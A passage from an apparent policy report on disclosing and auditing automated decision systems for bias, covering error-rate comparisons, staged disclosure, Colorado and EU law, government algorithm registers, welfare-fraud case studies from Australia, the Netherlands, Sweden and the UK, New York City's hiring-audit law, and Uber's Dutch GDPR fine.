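| Would not repay, approved | 150 | 50 |
| Would not repay, refused | 350 | 450 |
| All mistakes | 20% | 20% |
| Good borrowers refused | 10% | 30% |

The software is wrong about 20% of each group, but its mistakes mostly favour applicants from A and harm those from B. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, arose from the same pattern. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend.

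Under the proposal, the lender would have to disclose these figures and how it estimated them. The lopsided pattern would create a presumption that the design is at fault, and the lender would have to justify it or disclose more, such as its training data and what the model predicts. The lender might show that it has little repayment history for group B and that getting more would be expensive. Cofone and Strandburg don't think the lender should decide whether the expense is worthwhile, because it doesn't bear all the harm from wrong refusals.

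An organisation can be justified in making one kind of mistake more often than another. Refusing food aid to a family that needs it does more harm than giving it to one that doesn't, so an agency may reasonably accept more mistaken approvals than mistaken refusals.

An organisation's existing mistakes can also cast doubt on its reason for secrecy. If a lender already approves many people who don't repay, its objection that disclosure would lead to more such approvals is less convincing. This isn't conclusive, since a lender might tolerate 150 bad loans and be ruined by 400.

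### Where the proposal is open to challenge

A system that treats people with the same score the same way can produce a lopsided profile. Imagine a second lender that rates people "good" or "poor". In both groups, 80% of those rated good and 40% of those rated poor would repay. The lender lends to everyone rated good, which is 750 of 1,000 people in A and 250 of 1,000 in B.

In group A, 700 people would repay, and the lender refuses 100 of them (14%). In group B, 500 would repay, and it refuses 300 (60%). This gap is wider than the first lender's, even though each rating means the same thing for both groups. The cause might be a real difference in people's finances or a rating that is bad at finding good borrowers in B. The profile can't show which.

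Cofone and Strandburg treat such gaps only as warning signs, but groups differ in relevant ways in many real settings, so many systems could trigger the presumption. Regulators would then have to choose which to pursue. Cofone and Strandburg don't say how large a gap is too large, and they leave the line between good and poor quality to expert and political judgement.

Cofone and Strandburg write that if two groups have the same error profile, it is reasonable to conclude that the system is unbiased, but this holds only if the organisation measures errors against the right outcome. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have looked fair if its errors had been measured against patients' healthcare costs rather than their health needs.

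Where an organisation never learns how the people it rejected would have done, Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly or using the developer's test data. If the organisation can't produce any estimate, they consider that a warning sign in itself and say policymakers might ban the system until the organisation produces one.

Businesses may also reject the premise that they are agents of the public. Cofone and Strandburg base that premise on laws, such as those against discrimination, that already make private firms serve public ends, but they don't try to settle how far such duties should go.

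### Disclosing in stages

Much of the conflict between secrecy and accountability disappears if different people see different things. The table shows how the insurer might do this.

| Audience | What they get | What the insurer can hold back from them |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected applicant | The software's role, her score, the main reasons and the data about her | Weights, code and other people's records |
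| The public | What the model predicts, the kinds of data it uses, and pass and error rates by group | Individual inputs, weights, code and personal records |
| An auditor or regulator | Training data, inputs, weights, threshold and decision records, in confidence | Nothing relevant to the investigation |
| A court | Whatever the case requires, with access limited to the judge or to the other side's lawyers and experts | Material unrelated to the case |

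The applicant and the public would get their information routinely. The auditor would ask for more if the public figures looked uneven and the insurer couldn't explain them.

A general description cannot replace a detailed account of the stages. An insurer can truthfully say that its software takes fairness into account without revealing that most of the training examples came from men. Redacted code is more useful, at least to an auditor, because it can show how data move through the system.

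Auditors need to understand both data science and the field they are auditing. Someone who knows recruitment may not notice that the test data leave out rejected applicants, while a data scientist may not know that a "career break" is often maternity leave. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest unions or public-interest groups as trusted recipients, perhaps with a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent.

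Staged disclosure depends on the organisation being honest at the start. If it publishes false figures, an employee may be the only person who knows. Katyal therefore argues for stronger whistleblower protection, as well as codes of conduct and impact statements. Since 2016, US federal law has protected people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected legal violation.

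### What Colorado and the EU let organisations withhold

The Colorado General Assembly's act lets a company withhold a trade secret, but the company must disclose that it has done so. A developer must tell an employer if it is withholding information the employer needs for its rejection letters, and an employer must tell an applicant if it is withholding a trade secret or legally protected information from her.

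Because of this duty, she knows there is something to ask a regulator about. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required more. Developers would have had to cite the legal authority for withholding anything, and still provide enough information to meet the statute's requirements without revealing the secret. If a score was a main reason for a rejection, the employer would have had to state the score in the rejection letter. The rules adopted in November may differ.

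Under the preamble to the EU's GDPR, trade secrets may also limit what a person can see, but they should not be a reason to refuse all information. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, the Court of Justice left it to a regulator or court to balance trade secrets against the person's right to information.

Article 23 of the GDPR lets the EU and its member states pass laws restricting people's rights when this is necessary and proportionate, for example to detect crime or protect tax and social security systems. Where relevant, such a law must provide for telling people about the restriction, unless that would defeat its purpose. A tax authority might therefore be allowed to withhold its reasons for a decision without telling the person that it has done so.

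### What the fraud exemption does to bias tracing

Gaming is a more serious risk in fraud detection than in most hiring, because some of the people being checked are trying to deceive. It makes sense to keep the warning signs secret from them, but Colorado's exemption goes much further.

The act excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies from "consequential decisions", the term on which its main duties depend. It therefore doesn't require anyone to give notice of an exempt system, explain its decisions, offer human review or keep records of it. A separate clause lets organisations withhold information from people if disclosing it would compromise a legally required fraud-prevention programme. Unlike the trade-secret rule, this clause doesn't require them to say that they have withheld anything.

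The exemption's limits are unclear. It mentions identity checks, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law", and a company could argue that only the reporting controls have to be legally required. It is also unclear whether the exemption applies when an agency stops someone's benefits because of a fraud flag. Stopping benefits is normally a consequential decision, so the claimant could argue that the act covers it even if it doesn't cover the flag. The agency could reply that the whole process is fraud prevention. Organisations have an incentive to read the exemption broadly, and perhaps to describe a general risk score as a fraud score.

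The missing records matter because biased fraud checks can look unbiased if only their accuracy is compared. Suppose a welfare agency has 10,000 claimants in each of two groups, and 2% of each group are cheating. Its software flags 500 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, but is no better than picking names at random. Investigators find 10 cheats in A and 20 in B, so the flags are right 2% of the time in both groups. But 980 honest people in B have been investigated, compared with 490 in A. If the agency retrains the software on these results, the training data will contain twice as many cheats from B as from A.

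Publishing the share of each group that the agency flags would reveal the problem immediately without telling anyone how to avoid a flag. But Cofone and Strandburg may go too far in saying that such figures raise no legitimate concern about gaming. If members of group A learn that the agency checks only 5% of them, some may decide that cheating is worth the risk. The agency could instead publish only that it flags group B twice as often as group A, and give the underlying rates to an auditor.

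The EU's AI Act has a narrower exemption. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not software that detects financial fraud. A bank's fraud detector can therefore be exempt from the Act's duties on data and logging. The entry for public benefits has no exception for fraud detection, so a welfare agency may have to meet those duties if its software helps decide whether to grant, cut or reclaim a payment.

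Colorado could have kept the warning signs of fraud secret from claimants while requiring agencies and companies to keep records and show them to the Attorney General. The state's anti-discrimination laws still apply to fraud-detection systems, but someone who sues under them may need records that the new act doesn't require anyone to keep.

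## Experience in public bodies

Governments have been publishing lists of their automated systems for several years, and those lists have grown quickly since 2025. But most of the evidence of bias in public bodies' software has come from journalists, campaigners and inspectors who obtained results, code or internal tests, and in one case from a city that tested its own model and reported what went wrong.

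### What four governments disclose

| Scheme | What people can see | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) | A page for each tool: purpose, owner, human review, model, data and risks | 125 records in April 2026 | Government policy |
| Netherlands: Algorithm Register | A description of each algorithm | 1,450 descriptions in June 2026 | Voluntary |
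| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | An impact assessment for each system, and notices to people affected | More than 400 systems in a separate AI register | Binding on federal departments, but not a law |
| France: Law for a Digital Republic | A statement on each decision, and an explanation on request | No official national list | Law |

The UK government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in 2021, but few public bodies used it until ministers made it mandatory for central government in 2024. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) put the total at 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website. *The closest thing to a public register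 of government AI*, a later count by the independent research group Tesseract, found 136 records from 73 bodies.

The government says it met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool by the end of 2025. But the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded the many agencies attached to those departments. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of whether the records improve public understanding and trust, but does not give the findings.

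The Dutch Algorithm Register covers simple algorithms as well as AI. On 5 June 2026, its *Dashboard* (2026) listed 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 "impactful" algorithms and 757 others. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Rotterdam 28, while Maastricht, Dordrecht and Zwolle had joined without publishing any.

The register doesn't show which systems are missing from it, so auditors had to ask organisations what they used. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of them, about 22, were in the register, though 167 of the 433 were still experiments. Even in 2025, the tax office had published only 35 entries after identifying 84 impactful algorithms, according to a finance ministry letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

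In Canada, a federal department must complete an impact assessment and publish the result before it uses a system. Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*, a comparison by a British legal charity, explains that departments must also document the system's decisions and publish its source code, with some exemptions. Depending on the risk, they must tell people that a system will make all or part of a decision, and explain the decision afterwards.

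The directive originally covered only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. In 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario listed 303 automated tools in Canadian public bodies, when the federal government had published fewer than 30 impact assessments. Many of the 303 belonged to provinces, cities and police forces, which the directive doesn't bind. The federal government published its first AI register in November 2025.

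France comes closest to labelling each decision. Under a 2016 law, a public body that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision, even if an official made the final choice. On request, it must also explain how much the algorithm contributed, which data the algorithm used and how it weighted them in that person's case. A decision made by software alone is void if it lacks this notice.

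Larger French public bodies must publish the rules of their main algorithms online, but there is no official national list. A volunteer group, the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, started its own in 2024 with about 70 systems. That year the Defender of Rights, France's independent rights watchdog, found that public bodies often didn't meet their transparency duties. The law also exempts them where disclosure would hinder the detection of offences, and this exemption covers fraud-detection software.

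### Whether registers list the wrong systems

Critics say that officials register harmless tools and leave out the sensitive ones. Lawyers and researchers at a 2023 Public Law Project gathering broadly agreed that most UK records described low-impact tools. The Dutch auditors found that officials have an incentive to play down risk, because a system they classify as low-risk escapes the EU's stricter rules. The auditors' spokesman, Ewout Irrgang, described "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky" (Dutch News, 2024).

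The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also thinks voluntary registration has failed. In its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), it rated progress as insufficient for the second time in a row, because public bodies have little or no duty to register and so the public sees only a selection. It wants a legal duty to register soon.

The minister responsible had rejected one five months earlier. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), he wrote that the register had grown from 675 entries to 1,000 since January. Departments had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of the year, and he preferred to develop standards that auditors could check. He did ask the government's internal auditors to test whether the entries were accurate and complete.

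British officials mostly defend gaps in disclosure by saying that fraudsters could exploit the missing details. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, registered its best-known fraud model in December 2025. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields in which the department had withheld information. The withheld fields in the record itself, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, include the model's version, its training data and how representative those data are. An investigator would need all of these to trace a bias to its source.

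Caroline Selman of Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework". Someone refused information under the Freedom of Information Act can complain to a regulator. The government uses the same exemptions to leave fields in the register blank, but nobody can appeal against a blank field.

The criticism was more justified in 2023 than it is now, because Britain's most disputed welfare model has an entry and nearly half of the Dutch entries are in the two more serious categories. The larger problem today is that sensitive entries contain little information. Australia has the same problem with the AI statements that its federal agencies have had to publish since February 2025. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, found that many were hard to locate or uninformative.

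Few citizens are likely to read the records, but that may not matter much. According to the Open Government Partnership, an international body, members of the public consulted about the British scheme wanted specialists to be able to check the records on their behalf.

### Robodebt: a rule anyone could have checked

From 2016, the Australian government used software to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used no AI. It took a person's yearly pay from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight. If the person couldn't explain a difference, the government often treated the average as real income and demanded money back.

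Suppose a student earns A$13,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully declares no income. The software spreads her pay evenly over the Australian tax year, which runs from July to June, at A$500 a fortnight, so it finds 13 fortnights of undeclared earnings. The calculation would be right for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight. The government applied the same rule to everybody, but its errors fell on people with uneven earnings, such as casual and seasonal workers.

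The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It conceded in a court case in November 2019 that averages alone could not justify a debt. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

A letter saying "We divided your yearly pay by 26" would have shown the student the mistake at once, while one saying "a computer calculated this debt" would have helped her very little. The matching decision record would have listed her fortnightly income as A$500 and its source as a calculation from yearly tax data, so an official reading it could have seen that there was no evidence of what she had earned in any particular fortnight.

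Even so, I doubt that disclosure alone would have ended the scheme. Newspapers explained the averaging in early 2017, and the national ombudsman published a report on the scheme that April. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled in several cases that year that the averages proved nothing, but the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed nor changed its method. The public had known how the software worked for more than two years before a court case forced the government to stop.

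### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013, a learned model gave applications a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the staff who checked these applications received no explanation of the scores.

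The software was only one source of the discrimination. The authority also found that staff had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. In one early case, officials stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents, many of Turkish origin, who used the same childminding agency. The demand for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law that the highest administrative court accepted until 2019.

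If the tax office had disclosed when software was involved in a decision, a parent might have learned that software had picked her application for checking, but she would not have learned why. A record of the inputs would have shown that the software used nationality, but the tax office would probably have withheld it to protect its fraud checks. When parents asked for their files, they received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

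Labels would have been more useful to the regulator, who could have compared the cases the model selected with those staff selected and found that nationality influenced both. Neither labels nor records would have changed the repayment rule, which financially ruined people who were wrongly suspected.

The scandal was one reason for creating the algorithm register. The agency that now pays childcare benefits did not plan to register its own algorithms until 2026.

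### Rotterdam: the model and its training data

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city stopped in 2021, after its own audit office criticised the model. Reporters at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, then used freedom of information requests to get the model file, the list of its inputs and its training data. They published their findings with *Wired* in 2023.

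The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' opinions of people's appearance, and was trained on 12,707 past investigations. Because the reporters had the model, they could vary one detail of a person's profile and see how the score changed. It rose for women, parents, young people and those who struggled with Dutch.

The training data helped to explain one of these results. They contained very few young people, so the model had learned from a handful of cases to treat youth as suspicious. The list of inputs could not have revealed this, because it would have shown only that the model used age.

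The city had already switched the model off when the reporters published their investigation. The investigation was useful because it showed what other cities might find if they examined their own models.

### Sweden: outcomes and a random sample

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to pick out suspicious claims for the benefit paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. The agency refused to tell reporters how the model worked, so Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* got data from the inspectorate that oversees it. They published their results in November 2024.

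The data covered about 6,100 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, about 1,000 of them chosen at random. The reporters used the random cases to estimate how often each group made mistakes in its claims, so they could check whether the model flagged a group more often than its mistakes justified. The model flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree disproportionately often, and it was poor at catching men and richer people whose claims were wrong.

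The reporters never had the model. They could show that it treated groups unequally but not which input was responsible.

The inspectorate had reached a similar conclusion in 2018, finding that the model didn't treat people equally. The agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model. After the press reports, the Swedish data protection authority opened an investigation, and the agency took the model out of use in 2025. Outsiders had needed the same evidence the inspectorate had used, and enough publicity for it to have an effect.

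### The UK's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. Since 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each request is to be fraudulent. Staff review the riskiest requests and approve or refuse them.

DWP at first told Parliament only that its fairness analysis raised no "immediate concerns", and didn't publish it. Public Law Project criticised this in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity then obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request, and the *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the analysis revealed bias. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the redacted copy didn't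 show which age groups or nationalities the system treated worse.

DWP's newer analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), finally gave figures comparing how often the model flagged each group and how often staff then refused the request. DWP published only ratios between groups, so the table assumes that the model flags 100 people in each comparison group and that staff refuse 30 of them. The other rows apply DWP's ratios to those numbers, assuming each group makes the same number of requests.

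| Group | Flagged | Refused by staff | Approved by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nationals (comparison) | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Non-UK nationals | 227 | 66 | 161 |
| Aged 35–44 (comparison) | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Aged 55–65 | 280 | 49 | 231 |
| Single claimants (comparison) | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Couples | 83 | 6 | 77 |

Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be checked and then cleared. For people aged 55 to 65, the figure was about 3.3 times. Claimants who were cleared usually waited about a day longer, which matters to someone with no money but is far less serious than what happened to the Dutch parents.

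DWP's method for judging these results is odd. DWP counts a group's result as good if the two ratios point the same way. Couples pass because the model flags them slightly less often than single people and staff refuse them less often too. But staff uphold flags on couples only a quarter as often, so the model seems to be wasting checks on them. Nationality fails the test, although staff upheld flags equally often for both groups.

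That equality doesn't show that the model is fair either, because flags can be equally accurate in two groups and still fall unfairly on one, as in the earlier example of the welfare agency. To rule this out, DWP would need to know how common fraud is in each group. It already sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rates as low-risk, as the Swedish agency did with its random cases, but it published no breakdown of that sample by nationality.

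The analysis has other limits. DWP counts a flag as correct if staff refuse the request, so any bias among the staff would make the model look more accurate than it is. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP tested, because too few flagged claimants had answered its questions about race, disability and other characteristics. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

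DWP states that there is "no automated decision making" and that a human always decides. This is true of refusals but misleading overall, because requests that are not flagged are approved automatically. Those approvals are automated decisions by the definitions used here, though people are unlikely to complain about them.

Staff also don't know whether a request came from the model or from the random sample, and they never see a risk score. This is a sensible guard against automation bias that few employers match. But a refused claimant who was told only that "a member of staff decided" would not know that software had chosen her for checking, the step where the disparity arises. A truthful label would need to cover how claims are selected for checking as well as who makes the final decision.

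DWP promised to retrain the model, and in July it sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Trendall reported that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused. That is roughly £700 a request. The department wouldn't say whether the savings exceeded the cost.

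In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP showed IMA staff classified information, and that this assured them that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". The public can't check this. Even if it is true, it doesn't explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, since another input could be acting as a proxy for nationality. Confidential access works better if the inspector also publishes an explanation of the disparity in the public figures.

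There may be more disparities to find. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes internal documents, obtained by a campaign group, that showed disparities in several other models DWP was piloting.

### Amsterdam: a city that tested in the open

Amsterdam knew about Rotterdam's model and wanted to do better. Its Smart Check software was meant to help decide which welfare applications to investigate, a choice caseworkers had been making. The city picked a model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 inputs and left out nationality, sex and age. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, and the council opposed the project.

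The city trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations and tested it for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Developers reweighted the training examples until the gap had largely gone, then tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023.

During the pilot the bias changed direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more applications for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the ones with problems. The city dropped the model that November, after spending roughly €500,000, and went back to relying on caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported this in 2025, with the city's cooperation.

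Of the four, only Amsterdam found the problem before the software came into regular use, and it did so without a leak or court case. The pilot mattered because tests on old data had made the model look better than it was. But other governments may draw the wrong lesson, because the city drew a lot of criticism for a failure it chose to reveal, while cities that never test have no such failures to report.

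### How much access each test needed

| Case | Who obtained what | What they could find out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Reporters: model, inputs and training data | Which traits raised a score, and partly why | City had already stopped |
| Sweden | Reporters: outcomes, including random cases | Which groups the model flagged too often | Agency stopped using the model in 2025 |
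| UK | Charity: redacted analysis. Public: ratios between groups | That some groups got more unsuccessful checks | Retraining promised, model kept |
| Amsterdam | City: everything, including a live pilot | That the correction failed in practice | City dropped the model |

Naming the system wasn't enough to trace the bias in any of these cases. People who followed British welfare policy knew about the advances model long before its entry appeared, so they knew whom to ask, but measuring the bias required outcomes for each group. Although the reporters in Sweden measured it without the model, finding the cause in Rotterdam required both the model and its training data.

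In a similar case outside the four, France's family benefits agency refused to release the current code of its fraud-scoring model, so the campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained two older versions in 2023. Their weights showed that low income, unemployment and being a single parent raised a person's score. The following year, campaigners asked France's highest administrative court to ban the system.

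Inspectors can sometimes find problems without any publicity beforehand. In February 2026, Dutch justice inspectors criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to judge whether offenders would commit new crimes, as Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported. Sweden's inspectorate also found the problem in its case, but it had no power to make the agency act.

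A register would help people in this position more if each sensitive entry included how often the system flags each group, how often staff uphold the flags, and the results of a random sample. DWP already has most of these figures, and publishing them would do little to help fraudsters. Each entry could also list who holds the model and training data and which inspector may see them.

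## Experience in companies

Companies rarely publish lists of their automated systems the way governments now do. Outsiders usually learn what the software did only when a law requires employers to publish information, a regulator investigates or someone sues. When companies can decide for themselves whether a disclosure rule covers them, most disclose nothing.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

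New York City was the first place in the world to make employers audit commercial hiring software for bias. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that help choose whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, an employer that uses such a tool must

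- have an independent auditor check every year how candidates of each sex, race and ethnicity fare,
- post a summary of the results on its website, and
- tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses, and that they may ask for a different selection process.

The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 may keep using the tool as long as it posts the figure. The audits also leave out age and disability, two of the three grounds on which Mobley sued Workday.

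For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, 155 students checked what 391 employers had posted. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use these documents.

A longer search found little more. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit that employers, vendors or auditors had posted. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though not all of that software scores applicants.

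### Why silence proves nothing

A tool counts under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Suppose an employer gives a CV-matching score 30 points out of 100, a work sample 30 and an interview 40. The interview weighs most, so the employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply, even if the CV score often decides who gets the job.

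The employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the law, and it doesn't have to report that decision to anyone. An applicant who finds no audit on the employer's website can't tell whether it uses no software, uses software that it thinks falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing audit isn't evidence of a violation.

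The rule also gives employers a reason to decide that they aren't covered, because they then avoid paying an auditor and publishing figures that a rejected applicant's lawyer may use. Probably nobody will ask them to justify the decision. The published audits therefore come from employers that are unusually careful or expect good results, and are weak evidence about other employers.

The city could narrow this gap without widening the legal threshold by requiring every employer that scores applicants to file a short statement of how much weight it gives the score. An inspector could then check the statement against the employer's records.

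### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits in 44 reports. Just over half (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. Many audits compare a lot of small groups, so chance alone would produce some of these low ratios.

Missing information makes the ratios hard to trust in either direction. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose 200 applicants say they belong to group B and the software selects 60 of them, or 30%, the same rate as for the best-performing group. The reported ratio is 1.0. If another 100 applicants gave no race, and all of them were in fact from B, the true rate could be anywhere between these limits:

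- 60 ÷ 300 = 20%, if the software selected none of the 100, for a ratio of 0.67
- 160 ÷ 300 = 53%, if it selected all of them, for a ratio of 1.78

On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assigned the applicants whose group was unknown in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

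For software that gives a score, the law also makes auditors report the share of each group that scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth. With 200 applicants from each of two groups, 100 from each might score above the median, so the audit would report a ratio of 1.0. If 30 of the top 40 are from group A and 10 are from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

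Readers can learn nothing about an employer from some of the audits employers post. The law lets several employers pool their data, and Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same underlying results in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. One audit of another tool used randomly generated scores. Such scores don't depend on race or sex, so the audit will look fair whatever the software does.

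None of these audits would have found a biased recruiter, because they measure only the tool's output. They are also rarely useful for tracking a tool over time. Employers often replaced last year's report with this year's, and without a version number, a reader can't tell whether a change in the ratios came from new software or new applicants.

### The state's audit of the city

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was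 advised to complain to the employer.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. The department refused to look for violations beyond the complaints it receives or to study why it gets so few, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out the bias audits the law requires, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

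That defence is weak because all 32 companies had already published audits, so even a perfect review of them would have missed every employer that had posted nothing. Complaints are a poor substitute, since an applicant who gets no notice has no reason to suspect there is anything to complain about.

Little has changed in the law itself since then. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the department's planned rules up to June 2027, includes none on hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which may lead to amendments.

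### Layoff notices in New York and Connecticut

New York State requires large employers to notify it before mass layoffs. Since March 2025, the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job cuts, and employers that tick it must name the technology, such as AI. By early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and none had ticked the box. A 2026 Connecticut law also requires employers to state in their notices whether layoffs relate to AI or other technological change, but the notices filed there are too recent for a fair comparison.

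A count of zero may be too low, but it doesn't prove that employers are lying, because AI seldom replaces a whole department in one day. A company may stop hiring, find that the remaining staff manage with AI tools, and then cut jobs when sales fall. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce. That October he said that a round of 14,000 job cuts was about culture and not really driven by AI, and both statements could be true. An employer that fears losing trust by admitting to AI use can nearly always give another honest reason.

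Even an accurate answer would be little use for tracing bias, because the box covers the reason for the layoffs, not whether a person or a program selected the staff. A company might attribute layoffs to falling sales but use a program to rank staff for dismissal, or it might replace staff with a chatbot but have a manager choose whom to dismiss.

In the United States, employers that ask workers to sign away age discrimination claims in a group layoff generally have to give them a list of the job titles and ages of those selected and not selected. Suppose a unit has 50 workers aged 40 or over and 50 younger ones, and the list shows that the company dismissed 28 of the older workers and 12 of the younger. Then 44% of the older workers and 76% of the younger ones kept their jobs, an impact ratio of 0.58. The list would not show whether a person or a program made the selection, but an extra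 column could.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR fine so far. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers with low customer ratings and drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare. According to the regulator, it also permanently removed some of the drivers with low ratings. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, reports that Uber violated the GDPR by letting software alone make these decisions and by not telling drivers enough about them.

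The case began when 171 French drivers complained together through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. A single driver could have shown only that his own account had stopped working. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped drivers request data about the decisions. France's data protection authority, CNIL, received the complaint in 2020 and passed it to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for not informing drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026).

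Uber has appealed. Its defence, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters article, is that

- suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and a person reviewed any permanent removal,
- it never automated permanent removals at all, including those for low ratings, and
- the fine is out of proportion, because low ratings cost only 126 drivers in Europe their accounts in 2021.

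Uber also told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (*Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

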